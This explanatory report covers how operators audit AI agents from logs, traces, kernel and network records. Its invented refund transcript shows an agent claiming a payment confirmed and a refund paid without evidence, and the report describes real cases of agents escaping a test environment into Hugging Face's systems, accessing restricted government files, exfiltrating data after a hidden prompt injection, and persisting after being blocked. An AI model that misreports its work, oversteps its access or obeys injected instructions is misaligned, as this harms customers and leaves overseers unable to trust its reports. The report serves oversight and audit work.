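# What logs can and cannot show about an AI agent's actions in production

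## How an agent run produces a log

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and using tools to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like look up a customer's order, issue a payment or send an email. Companies run agents in production, meaning on real orders and real customers, often with no person watching. If a customer later complains, the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) has to find out what the agent read, sent and concluded. The operator's main source is the log, the records that the software around the model wrote as the agent worked.

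*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The operator now needs to know what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that in most deployed agent systems nobody can answer these questions with confidence. How much the operator can find out depends on what the software recorded and when, which follows from how agents work.

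### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a second program, the harness, to do things like open a database or send an email. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as all the code that runs between calls to the model. This code assembles the model's input, executes the tools and usually writes the log. It also has a large effect on how the agent performs, so a log documents the model and the harness together. The paper cites comparisons in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in the tokens (word fragments) they used per solved task, and in which the ranking of models reversed from one harness to another.

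A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The harness first assembles the context, which is the text that the model receives at that step. In Codex, the context consists of standing instructions, a definition of each available tool, a description of the agent's permissions and working directory, and the user's request. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names the shell tool and gives a command to print the file README.md. At this point the model has only generated the text of the call, and the command has not run.

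The harness then executes the call and collects the result, here the contents of the file. It appends both the call and the result to the conversation, each with the same identifier so a program can pair them. It then sends the longer conversation back to the model. Codex resends the history with every request because it does not rely on the server to store earlier steps. The model receives a tool's output only as text in its next context. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the task.

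Harnesses differ in ways that affect how to read their logs. The robot-control harness in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) accepts only one tool call per step, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. Anthropic's kit for building agents, documented in *How the agent loop works*, lets the model request several calls at once and can run read-only tools concurrently. When calls run concurrently, the order of lines in a log may not show which result belongs to which call, so a reader needs the identifiers to match them. The meaning of "turn" also varies. Bolin uses it for the whole path from a user's message to the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls, while Anthropic uses it for a single round trip between model and tools. "Step" is a safer word for one call to the model and the tool calls that result from it.

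The conversation grows with every step, so a long run can exceed the amount of text the model can take in. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for this after each tool result and, above a set threshold, compacts the context before continuing. Compaction in Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary, and the documentation warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. Codex now uses a form of compaction whose output includes an encrypted item that the operator cannot read. After compaction, the context is no longer the same text as the full history. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish the two as "working context" and "session history". Anyone using a log as evidence has to make the same distinction, because an entry from step 2 shows that the harness held certain text at that step, but not whether the model still had that text in its context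 at step 40.

### A constructed example

The log below is an invented example. An online shop has given an agent four tools, which look up orders, look up payments, issue refunds and send emails.

| Line | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | user | "Check whether order 4417 was paid; if so, refund it and tell the customer." |
| L2 | tool call | get_order |
| L3 | tool result | shipped, total 128.40, payment reference empty |
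| L4 | tool call | get_payment |
| L5 | tool result | timeout |
| L6 | agent | "Payment confirmed, 128.40." |
| L7 | tool call | issue_refund for 128.40 |
| L8 | tool result | HTTP 200, body "queued" |
| L9 | tool call | send_email: "Your refund has been paid." |
| L10 | tool result | accepted |
| L11 | final report | "Order was paid, refund completed, customer informed." |

A timeout (L5) means that no answer arrived within the time the harness or the tool allowed. HTTP 200 (L8) is the standard code a web server sends when it has handled a request without an error, and the body is whatever text the server sends with it.

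The loop called the model five times in this run. The model produced L2 after receiving L1, L4 after L3, L6 and L7 after L5, L9 after L8, and L11 after L10. L6 and L7 must come from the same reply, assuming the usual rule that a reply without a tool call ends the task. If the model had produced L6 alone, the run would have ended before the refund call. A reader who does not know this rule could mistake L6 for a separate step and assume that an unlogged check took place between it and the refund.

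### Log, transcript, trace and span

Engineers and AI researchers use "log" in slightly different senses. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does, and its *Logs* documentation defines a log as a single text record with a timestamp. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other bodies, applies the word to any records that arise from the use of an AI system. These include the model's inputs and outputs, tool calls, tool results, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. This report uses the second sense because it is more useful for agents. The log is the whole collection, and a line or entry is one record in it.

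The transcript is the part of the log that records a run's messages, tool calls and tool results in order. L1 to L11 are only a transcript, with no timestamps, token counts or identifiers. Dubois and colleagues treat tool results as something agent logs may contain in addition to the transcript, so an operator who receives "the transcript" from a supplier should check that it includes them. Without the tool results in L3, L5, L8 and L10, the example would look like an uneventful refund.

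A trace records one run as timed, nested operations called spans. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start time, an end time, the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the outermost span, the identifier of its parent. If the shop's harness had recorded the example as a trace, the outermost span would cover the whole run, with five spans inside it for the model calls and four for the tool executions. A trace improves on a flat list by adding nesting and timing. OpenTelemetry notes elsewhere that a single log event doesn't show how it relates to others, and in the example only L8's position suggests that it answers L7. However, a trace need not include any of the text exchanged. A span for get_payment with a start time, an end time and an error status is valid even if it contains neither the question nor the reply.

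### Who writes each line

The harness wrote all eleven lines of the example, but the text in them came from different sources. A person typed L1. The model generated L2, L4, L6, L7, L9 and L11. The contents of L3, L8 and L10 came from the software behind the tools, and L5 could have come from that software or from the harness when it timed out. An entry shows at most that its writer handled the text at that moment. Because the harness copied L6 faithfully, the entry is good evidence that the model produced those words, but it isn't evidence about the payment.

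A harness can write a record whenever text passes through it: when it sends a context to the model, when the reply arrives, before and after each tool call, when it compacts the context, and when the run ends. Anthropic's kit emits a message after each model reply and another after each tool execution. It also offers hooks, which can run the operator's own code before a tool executes, after it returns, and before compaction, when Anthropic suggests archiving the full transcript. The hooks run in the operator's application, so the operator can record more without adding to the model's context.

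A record written before execution shows that the model requested an action, but only a later record can show that the harness carried it out. A tool result alone does not prove that the tool ran, because when Anthropic's harness denies a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool result. A run that reaches its limit on steps or cost also lacks a final report, because the kit ends it with an error message that contains no final text.

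In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes every record and appends it to a store that the agent cannot modify. They reject having the model keep the log by summarising its own steps, because it may misreport what it read or why it acted. They explicitly assume that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator does not rewrite the store. They also concede that an attacker may steer the agent onto a channel that the harness does not log. Destination records can help in that case. The payment provider and the mail server behind the shop's tools presumably keep such records, which do not depend on the shop.

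### Monitoring a service and reconstructing a run

Most operators already monitor their software with probes that check at intervals whether a service responds and dashboards that count errors and slow requests. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains why this is not enough for agents. Conventional monitoring treats a service that returns HTTP 200 as healthy, but a health probe cannot tell whether a reply with that code is correct. With conventional software, an engineer can often make up for this by replaying the failure, since the same program with the same input should do the same thing. An agent may take a different path each time it gets the same input, so running it again is a poor way to find out what it did yesterday. A failure may also appear well after its cause. In the paper's example, an outdated memory entry at step 3 causes a visible failure only at step 18.

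Nian and colleagues distinguish observability, which lets an operator see that something happened, from auditability, which requires a record sufficient to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. They propose measuring a log by its action coverage rate, the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record, and its record fidelity, the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. In their simplest case, an agent calls a database and the log records the call but omits the query and the data returned, so it scores well on coverage and poorly on fidelity.

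Missing fields also limit what a log can show about compliance, as Nian and colleagues state in a short proposition. Suppose a rule requires a user's approval before a certain tool runs, but the log format has no field for approvals. Then the log cannot show whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. The correct finding is "undecidable", rather than "complied" or "violated", even if the log records no violation.

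*Auditable Agents* is a position paper, and its experiments rely on tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves. They have not yet completed an audit of a deployed system. But the distinction does not depend on those experiments, and *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar position that execution records are necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

Even a complete record would need further work to show which evidence supports a run's outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced its outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. A tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and a correct final answer does not reveal which evidence, if any, supports it. *LEDGER* (2026) assigns this work to a review layer above the monitoring system. The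 monitoring system records the prompts, tool calls and errors, and the review layer organizes them by claim so that a person can trace a reported result to the entries that support it.

A dashboard for the refund run would show four tool calls, one timeout and a normal ending with a final report. An operator who has to account for order 4417 needs to ask three other questions about the same eleven lines. The first is what the agent read. L6 contains an amount and the word "confirmed", and the operator needs to check whether each has a source in an earlier line. The second is what the agent sent and what happened as a result. L7 and L9 are requests and L8 and L10 are the replies, but the log doesn't show the customer's bank account or inbox. The third is what the agent concluded and on what grounds. L11 contains three claims, and each needs its own support.

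## Showing what the agent sent and what happened as a result

The refund request in L7 and the email in L9 are the two actions in the example run that reach beyond the shop's own software. L11 reports both as finished. To check that, an operator has to follow each action through five stages. The model requests the action, a person or a rule permits it, the harness executes it, the recipient accepts it, and it takes effect. An action can stop at any stage, and the evidence for each stage is usually in a different record.

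### From request to effect

| Stage | What can prove it | Refund | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The model's tool call | L7 | L9 |
| Permitted | A decision by a person or a policy check, recorded outside the model | No record | No record |
| Executed | A record made while the tool runs, or a reply that only a running tool could produce | L8, indirectly | L10, indirectly |
| Accepted | The recipient's reply, or the recipient's own log | L8, if the payment provider sent the reply | L10, if the customer's mail server sent the reply |
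| Effective | The destination's record of the outcome | No record | No record |

L7 is good evidence that the model requested a refund of 128.40. It contains no order number or payment reference, so it doesn't show which payment the refund would reverse. This omission is more serious because the order lookup in L3 had returned an empty payment reference.

L8 shows that the refund request got further, but how far depends on which server sent the reply. The word "queued" suggests that this server put the refund in line for later processing. If the server belongs to the payment provider, L8 shows that the provider accepted the request. If it belongs to an internal refund service that forwards the shop's requests in batches, the provider may not have received anything yet. L8 does not show that money moved in either case. The email in L9 told the customer "Your refund has been paid", but the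 log contained no evidence of that at the time.

The email has the same gap at its last stage. Mail systems commonly accept a message before they know whether they can deliver it, and a rejection can arrive minutes or hours later, so L10 shows only that a mail server accepted the message. L9 also omits the address, so confirming "customer informed" in L11 requires both the address the harness used and a delivery record for it.

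A request can also take effect even if the agent never receives a reply. The timeout in L5 did no harm because get_payment only reads data. If L8 had recorded a timeout, the provider might still have issued the refund and its reply been lost. An agent that tried again could then refund the customer twice, and the log would show one failed refund and one successful one.

### Who acted and who allowed it

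None of the eleven lines records a permission check. L1 authorises a refund only if somebody paid for the order, and the only attempt to check that condition ended in the timeout. The shop may have other rules, such as requiring a member of staff to approve refunds above a certain amount. If the log has no field for approvals, compliance with such a rule is undecidable in Nian and colleagues' sense of the word.

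An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine lists the fields that would fill this gap. For identity, an operator needs a unique identifier for the agent, a named owner, a record of who approved its deployment, and a list of the credentials it uses. Agents often use a service account shared with other software, or an access token borrowed from an employee. In the refund example, the payment provider's log might then show only that "the shop" issued a refund, which a clerk or another program could also have done.

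According to the article, evidence of authorisation should include the permissions in force at the time of the action: which tools the agent could use, what its access token covered, and any limits by time or task. A written policy of minimal access does not prove that the agent had minimal access at that time. The operator also needs a record of the authorisation decision, including the policy version, the inputs and any human approval. The article argues that a separate policy layer should make and record this decision, because the model's own reasoning is not independent evidence that it had permission. That layer should also record refusals, because an agent may try another route after being refused, and an investigator who sees only the successful attempt will not know that an earlier one was refused.

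### Five places to record an action

An operator can record the same action at several points between the model and the recipient. The table lists what the record at each point would normally contain about the refund in L7.

| Layer | What it contains | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript | The amount in L7 and the word "queued" in L8 | Anything the tool did but did not return as text | Storage and protection of customer data |
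| OpenTelemetry spans, default settings | The name of the tool, start and end times, any error | The amount and the reply | Low, because the spans are small |
| Operating-system records | The process that ran and its outgoing connection | Everything on the provider's machines | Slower running, large volumes of events |
| Network records | The address, time and volume of the traffic | The content, if encrypted, and the tool call behind it | Low for connection data, high for decrypted content |
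| Destination records | The refund itself and its current state | The run and the reason behind the request | Another organisation's cooperation, and the work of matching |

The transcript is the best of the five for content, but it records side effects poorly. If a tool runs a script, the transcript contains the command and the output the tool returned. The script may also open other files or start other programs, but the transcript shows this only if the tool prints it.

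### OpenTelemetry's fields and the opt-in rule

Many agent products write traces using OpenTelemetry's conventions, which standardize field names and meanings so that one query works on records from different suppliers. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The creation span applies mostly to agents that run as a remote service. Both spans carry the agent's identifier, name and version where these exist, and the invocation span adds a conversation identifier.

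OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover the steps inside a run. Each call to a model gets a span that must include the operation and the provider. It should also include the model requested, the model that responded, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped. The provider field may be wrong, because the recording software fills it in to the best of its knowledge and several companies offer models through the same interface. Each tool execution gets a span called "execute_tool" followed by the tool's name. Its main fields are the tool's name, the call's identifier and, after a failure, the type of error. The conventions list no field for approval or permission on this span.

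Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, but should give operators a setting that turns capture on. Tool arguments and tool results are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that the text is often large and sensitive, storage is expensive, and regulations may restrict who can see user data.

With default settings, a trace of the refund run would show that the agent called issue_refund, when the call started and ended, and that it returned no error. It would not contain 128.40, "queued", or the text of the email, so an investigator could easily conclude that the refund had been completed. The trace might not show the timeout in L5 either. If the tool reports the timeout as an error, the span should carry the error type "timeout", but if the tool returns the word "timeout" as ordinary text, the span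 may look like a successful lookup.

Under the conventions, operators who want to record the content can either write it into the spans or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option suitable for manageable volumes and for settings such as testing before release, and recommends the second for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Storing the text separately lets operators restrict access to it more tightly than access to the timings, but the trace is then only as complete as the external store. With either option, filters may shorten or remove messages before they are saved.

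A missing span is weak evidence that no tool call took place. Application code often runs tools directly, automatic recording may miss these calls, and OpenTelemetry's conventions encourage developers to add the spans by hand. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry still classed these conventions as "Development" and said that software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep its older format by default.

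### What one production agent logs

Products can record more than the conventions specify by default. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* documents the log of an agent that investigates and handles incidents in the company's Azure cloud service. The agent writes nine types of event to a database that the customer can query. These events cover replies to the user, calls to a model, tool executions, the start and end of sessions, routing between agents, handoffs, the state of incidents, Azure commands, and human decisions to approve or reject a proposed action.

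Every tool execution produces a start event with the arguments and an end event with the tool's output, linked by a shared call identifier. If this product had run the refund task, the operator would have the amount and the word "queued" without changing any setting. A start event with no matching end event would show that the harness began a call but never recorded its result, which is useful to know after a crash. The approval events record the "permitted" stage, and the incident records also show whether the agent worked autonomously or under review.

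Microsoft says the trail is meant to include the full chain of reasoning, but the fields it lists for model calls cover only the agent, the model, the conversation and the token counts. Another field records whether the agent mitigated an incident, but the documentation doesn't explain how the product sets it. An operator who needs to prove that the incident ended should check that field against the affected service's records, just as the shop needs the payment provider's record and can't rely on L11.

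### Operating-system records

An agent that runs commands on a computer leaves traces in the operating system even if its harness doesn't log them, because the kernel starts every process, opens every file and makes every network connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses this to observe an agent from outside its own code. The tool relies on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. One program reads the agent's traffic with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it in plain text. Another collects kernel events from the agent's process and all its descendants.

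AgentSight then connects the two streams using records of which process started which, closeness in time (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's response), and matches between the text of the response and the arguments of system events, such as the same file name in both. A second language model reads the combined trace and explains anything suspicious. In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction that led a coding agent to send the machine's file of user accounts to an outside server. The theft was disguised as a build step, so a transcript might have shown only an ordinary build command. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score.

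Zheng and colleagues found that their tool slowed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by an average of 2.9% over three programming tasks, each run three times with and without the tool. That is a small test, and the detection results are case studies with no error rates. Zheng and colleagues also claim that the three signals together establish causal links "definitively", which later work on the same problem gives reason to doubt.

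*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the calls an agent declares from the effects the system observes. A record of a process contacting a server doesn't show which agent asked for it. When several agents work at once, matching calls to processes by time alone can attribute one agent's actions to another. *ExecWeave* therefore stores the agent's declarations and the system's observations separately, and treats any link between them as a further claim with its own evidence.

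The joining method has three steps:

1. ExecWeave takes a command that the agent declared in a tool call and opens a search window at that moment. The window closes after three seconds by default, or earlier if the call's result or a later command appears in the log.
2. It collects the processes that started in the window and match the command by program name, by the beginning of the command line, or by identical arguments.
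3. It creates a link only if exactly one process matches. If *K(s)* is the set of observed processes that match a declared command *s*, then *s* gets a link to process *r* only when *K(s)* = {*r*}. With no match or several, ExecWeave abstains.

ExecWeave labels every such link as inferred and non-causal. It also computes a score for each link but never uses it to choose between candidates. It grades the evidence behind each finding on a separate scale from A to D. An A means the system traced a file or network event directly to a process, and a D means the link was inferred. A U marks support that is missing or unclassified. Each finding takes the grade of its weakest supporting link. The grade does not reflect how serious the behaviour is, so a serious accusation may rest on grade D evidence.

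Making no link when the match is ambiguous prevents only some false links. In tests with synthetic events, ExecWeave correctly made no link when several processes matched, whereas a rule that always picked the nearest process made false links. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the data and left one lookalike, ExecWeave could link the command to the lookalike. A unique match among the observed processes therefore doesn't prove that the link is correct, because the true process may be missing from the data. A much simpler rule based on the program's path did equally well on these tests, so they don't show a benefit from ExecWeave's more elaborate matching. AgentSight uses similar timing and argument signals, so it may also make false links when the true process is missing, but Wong and Chen did not test it.

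ExecWeave's portable version can miss short processes because it checks which processes are running only at intervals, and a process can start and finish between two checks. Wong and Chen ran 30 trials for each combination of process length and interval. Processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds showed up in 18 of 30 trials when checks ran every 20 milliseconds, and in none when they ran every 500 milliseconds. Even processes that lasted about 263 milliseconds showed up in only 13 of 30 trials at the 500-millisecond interval. An investigator who finds no trace of a command in such records can't conclude that it never ran.

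ExecWeave also slowed workloads much more than AgentSight did. The median slowdown was 408.8% on a very short workload, 85.2% on a medium one and 62.3% on the longest, which took about four seconds without observation. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because Wong and Chen used workloads full of file operations and new processes, while two of the three AgentSight tasks probably spent much of their time waiting for a model's response, which makes the slowdown from recording look smaller. ExecWeave has had one test with a real agent framework, in which it resolved all three references from agents to processes. All of the measurements come from Linux.

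Operating-system records are most useful for agents that write code or administer machines. They would add little to the refund case, because the important events happened elsewhere. The shop's server could show a connection to the payment provider just after L7, but Wong and Chen point out that local observation can't show what a remote service did with a request. A record of an opened file followed by a connection also doesn't prove that the file's contents left the machine, since neither of ExecWeave's collectors tracks individual bytes.

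### Network records

Firewalls and proxies, which control or relay a network's traffic, can log the address, time and size of each connection. These records don't depend on the harness, so they can reveal actions that the harness didn't log. Infosecurity Magazine reported that an agent under evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that obscures the source of traffic, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

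A network log can show that something was sent and when. Encryption normally hides the content, and a service like Tor also hides the final recipient. An operator can route traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, but then the proxy holds every password and customer record that passes through. Zheng and colleagues read the traffic inside the agent's process partly because they considered packet capture and proxies less efficient and harder to manage. For the refund, a network log would establish at most that the shop's server sent a small amount of data to the provider's address. That would support "executed" but would not show the amount refunded.

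### Destination records and the Hugging Face intrusion

Normally, only the destination's records can show the final stage. The payment provider records whether the refund is waiting, paid or rejected, and a mail provider records delivery. To use these records, the shop has to find the entry that belongs to L7. L8 contains no refund identifier, so the operator would have to search by amount and time. Another refund of 128.40 on the same afternoon could then produce the same kind of false match that Wong and Chen found. A harness can avoid this by sending a unique identifier with each request and logging the identifier that comes back.

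An incident in July 2026 shows how much destination records can add. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages during the evaluation. Some of the agents' activity left the test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The activity ran from 9 to 13 July.

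Hugging Face, the destination, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, the operator, did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an automated system had flagged the compromise by correlating several signals in the company's security records. At that point Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the same day, still unaware of its own part in it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began to investigate the escape on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation, and Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident. The credentials connected the two companies' findings, as a shared request identifier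 would connect the records in the refund case.

*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the full reconstruction Hugging Face published on 27 July, draws on the agent's logs as well as the company's own. According to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from an outside server that the agent had used as a base. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from those logs and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They matched the actions to shell commands and then to the records of Hugging Face's own machines and interfaces. The total covers only the actions they could recover, so the true number may be higher.

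With both kinds of record, the investigators could separate attempts from effects. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, noted that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service carried the setting "DryRun=True", which makes the service simulate the action without carrying it out. A list of command names alone would have suggested an attempt to destroy data, and so would a default OpenTelemetry trace, which omits arguments such as this setting.

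The estimate of the damage also became more precise. On 16 July Hugging Face knew of access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers. By 27 July it could say that the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test the agent was trying to pass. The only customer records the agent had read were operational data about search queries.

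The agent had encrypted its payloads, and the investigators could decipher most but not all of them. In the longer extract that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that reconstructing so many actions by hand was impractical. It used language models to rebuild the timeline, and reported that this took hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the task because the logs were full of attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines. Using a model adds a possible source of error, although the investigators could check its output against two independent sets of records.

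Hugging Face's records were also limited, because a destination can log only what reaches it. Forlini reports that OpenAI later confirmed its models had broken into four accounts on four public services. Finding all four required evidence from the operator.

### The Services Australia access

Destination records help only if someone recognises the relevant entry. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal. Services Australia, the agency concerned, learned of it from a notification on 10 September, 84 days later. Infosecurity Magazine's article gives both dates but not what the portal had logged or when OpenAI first noticed the access.

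If the portal kept an ordinary access log, the agent's requests were probably in it from the first day. Such a log typically gives an address, a time and a file name for each request, which may not show that the visitor was an AI agent or that the access was unauthorised. The operator's transcript, if it included the tool calls and results, would have shown the restriction the agent met and the files it then obtained, but someone at OpenAI still had to read it, recognise what had happened and tell the agency. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems within about a week of the first recorded action because those systems were already correlating security events, so it did not have to wait for the operator to find the run.

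## Telling what the agent read from what it guessed

The refund in the example run depends on L6, where the agent wrote "Payment confirmed, 128.40." If the agent had seen a payment record, it followed the instruction in L1. If it guessed, the shop may have refunded an order that nobody paid for. L6 would read the same either way, so the operator has to compare it with what the model had received by that point.

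### Four meanings of "the agent read the file"

A person who says that an agent read a file can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Fact | What can show it | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requested the content | A tool call | L2 requests the order, L4 the payment |
| The tool returned the content | A tool result that contains it | L3 contains the order, L5 contains no payment data |
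| The content reached the context | A saved copy of the text the harness sent to the model | No record, though a simple harness would have passed L3 on whole |
| The content affected the output | A comparison with what the agent would have written without it | No direct record, though the 128.40 in L6 suggests that L3 did |

Operators often have nothing for the third row, because OpenTelemetry's conventions leave the model's input out of a trace by default.

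Content can also enter the agent's context without the agent requesting it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents and one file of project rules, notes that the software around the model may insert such a file automatically, so a log with no read call doesn't prove that the agent never received the file. If the software did insert the file, a later read call records the agent rereading text it already had.

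### How content gets lost on the way to the model

Tools and harnesses often truncate long material. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines a research assistant that answers questions about a historical archive of 17,807 documents. One of its tools searched a document for a term but checked only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field. When it found nothing, it still reported "Searched the FULL text". In one case the term began at character 1,000,072. Another tool fetched at most 20 documents per year and reported "Found 20 document(s)" for 1920, although the archive held 4,772 from that year. The log of either call would look complete, with a request, a result and a plain statement of what the tool had covered. A harness can also shorten a tool result before passing it to the model. If the log keeps the full version, it contains text that the model never received.

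During compaction, a model usually writes the summary, so a figure in it may be miscopied or invented. The operator should trace the figure back to the tool result that the summary replaced. If the compacted context survives only as an encrypted item, which Codex can produce, nobody outside the provider can check what information the model still had.

"Caching" can mean two things. A tool may answer from a stored copy of an earlier result. The log then shows a normal request and reply, even though the tool didn't open the file at that time and the content may be out of date. Model providers also cache the processing of text that a harness sends repeatedly. This saves time and money, but the text stays in the context, so a high count of "cached" tokens doesn't mean the model skipped them.

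Many agents receive only fragments of their documents. A retrieval system splits each document into passages and passes on those that seem to match the question. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes similar memory systems, which store material outside the model and retrieve a selection when it seems relevant. The selection competes with other material for limited space in the context. If the log records only "retrieved: refund_policy.pdf", the model may have received one paragraph of a forty-page document. The operator needs the text of the passages, or at least their positions in the document.

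Even when an operator can prove that content such as a warning reached the context, the agent may not have visibly acted on it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that were blocked by something outside their control. In one run the agent had to fix code in a folder that it had no permission to change. By step 5 the system had refused its edit, shown it that the administrator owned the folder, and refused its attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept trying until it ran out of steps. Across eight models, 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help had collected enough evidence to show that they needed it, yet 33.5% continued until they had used up their budget.

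### Tracing a statement value by value

An operator can check any sentence that an agent wrote with the following procedure.

1. Split the sentence into values that a record could confirm or refute. Amounts, dates, names and counts are the obvious ones, but a state such as "paid" is also a value, and so is a claim that some action took place.
2. Collect everything the model received before it wrote the sentence, including instructions, user messages, tool results, and any files, memories or summaries that the harness inserted. Later entries don't count, so L8 can't be a source for L6.
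3. Search for each value in every form it could take. An amount of 128.40 may appear as "128,40" or as 12840 cents.
4. Read each match in its place and check that it refers to the same thing.
5. Label the value. It is "found" if material from outside the model contains it with the same meaning, and "derivable" if it follows from such material by a step that the reader can repeat. If it appears only in something the agent wrote earlier, the label is "own text only". Otherwise it is "found nowhere".

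| Value | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L6: 128.40 | Found | L3 gives it as the order total |
| L6: payment confirmed | Found nowhere | L3 has an empty payment reference, and L5 is a timeout |
| L7: refund of 128.40 | Found | L3 again, but as an order total and not as a payment |
| L9: refund has been paid | Found nowhere | L8 says "queued" |
| L11: order was paid | Own text only | L6 |
| L11: refund completed | Own text only | L9 |
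| L11: customer informed | Derivable in a weak sense | L9 and L10 show that a server accepted an email |

A plain text search would have given the wrong result for the most important value, because the word "paid" appears before L6 in L1, where it is part of the question the agent had to answer. L3 supports 128.40 as the order total, but L6 puts the figure next to "Payment confirmed", as if the agent had seen a payment of that size.

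The "own text only" label keeps reviewers from counting an agent's repetition of a statement as support for it. A reviewer who searches backwards from L11 will find "Payment confirmed" in L6 and may stop there. But L6 is the agent's own unsupported statement, and L11 adds no evidence for it.

If L3 had listed three items at 42.80 each and no total, 128.40 would be derivable by multiplication. But the reviewer should accept only calculations that the task called for, because with enough numbers, some calculation will produce almost any figure. Ten prices can be added in 1,013 different combinations of two or more.

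Claims that something is absent need a separate check. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts an agent's claims by source, with categories for direct tool output, inference, comparison, outside sources, absence and claims with no basis. Its system accepts a claim of absence only if the tool returned an empty result. If L6 had read "No payment found", the timeout in L5 would not have supported that either, because a timeout doesn't show whether a payment exists. Even an empty result may mislead, as the archive's million-character limit shows.

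A program can do part of this work. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The scoring program extracts values such as temperatures, prices and dates from each answer, and checks that every one appears in the correct tool result or the user's question, or follows from them by a simple calculation or unit conversion. This requires knowing the correct tool result, which was possible because the tools were simulated. Gurram also tested a much cruder monitor on GPT-4o-mini, which withheld any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, so it did worse than withholding answers at random, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported values. When a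 program like this finds no source for a value, that is a reason to check the log, but it isn't enough to report as a finding.

A value can also match what the agent read and still be wrong. The answer that the archive holds 20 documents from 1920 can be wrong even though it matches the words "Found 20 document(s)". In another case, the archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and nearly every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan. An agent once cited a document number as a scan number, and the reference looked valid but led to the wrong item. Step 4 would catch this error if the log records which numbering system the number belongs to.

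Jeffries tested the effect of the tool's wording by giving three recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the same results in a misleading and a complete version. With the misleading text, between 62% and 100% of answers claimed too much, depending on the type of defect. The complete text reduced this to 8% for the extent of a search, 0% for totals and 20% for estimates, but 94% of answers still confused the two kinds of number. The complete text also included some instructions for handling the result, so the added facts alone don't explain the improvement. Models acting as checkers had the same difficulty. For the first three defects, they accepted false answers in all 90 judgments when they saw the misleading text, and in none when they saw the complete text. A reviewer who compares an answer only with the tool result can't notice what the tool left out.

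### Why a match is not proof of reading

An agent that never saw a record may still write down the correct value. How much a match proves depends on how likely a guess was to produce it. Statisticians express this with a likelihood ratio:

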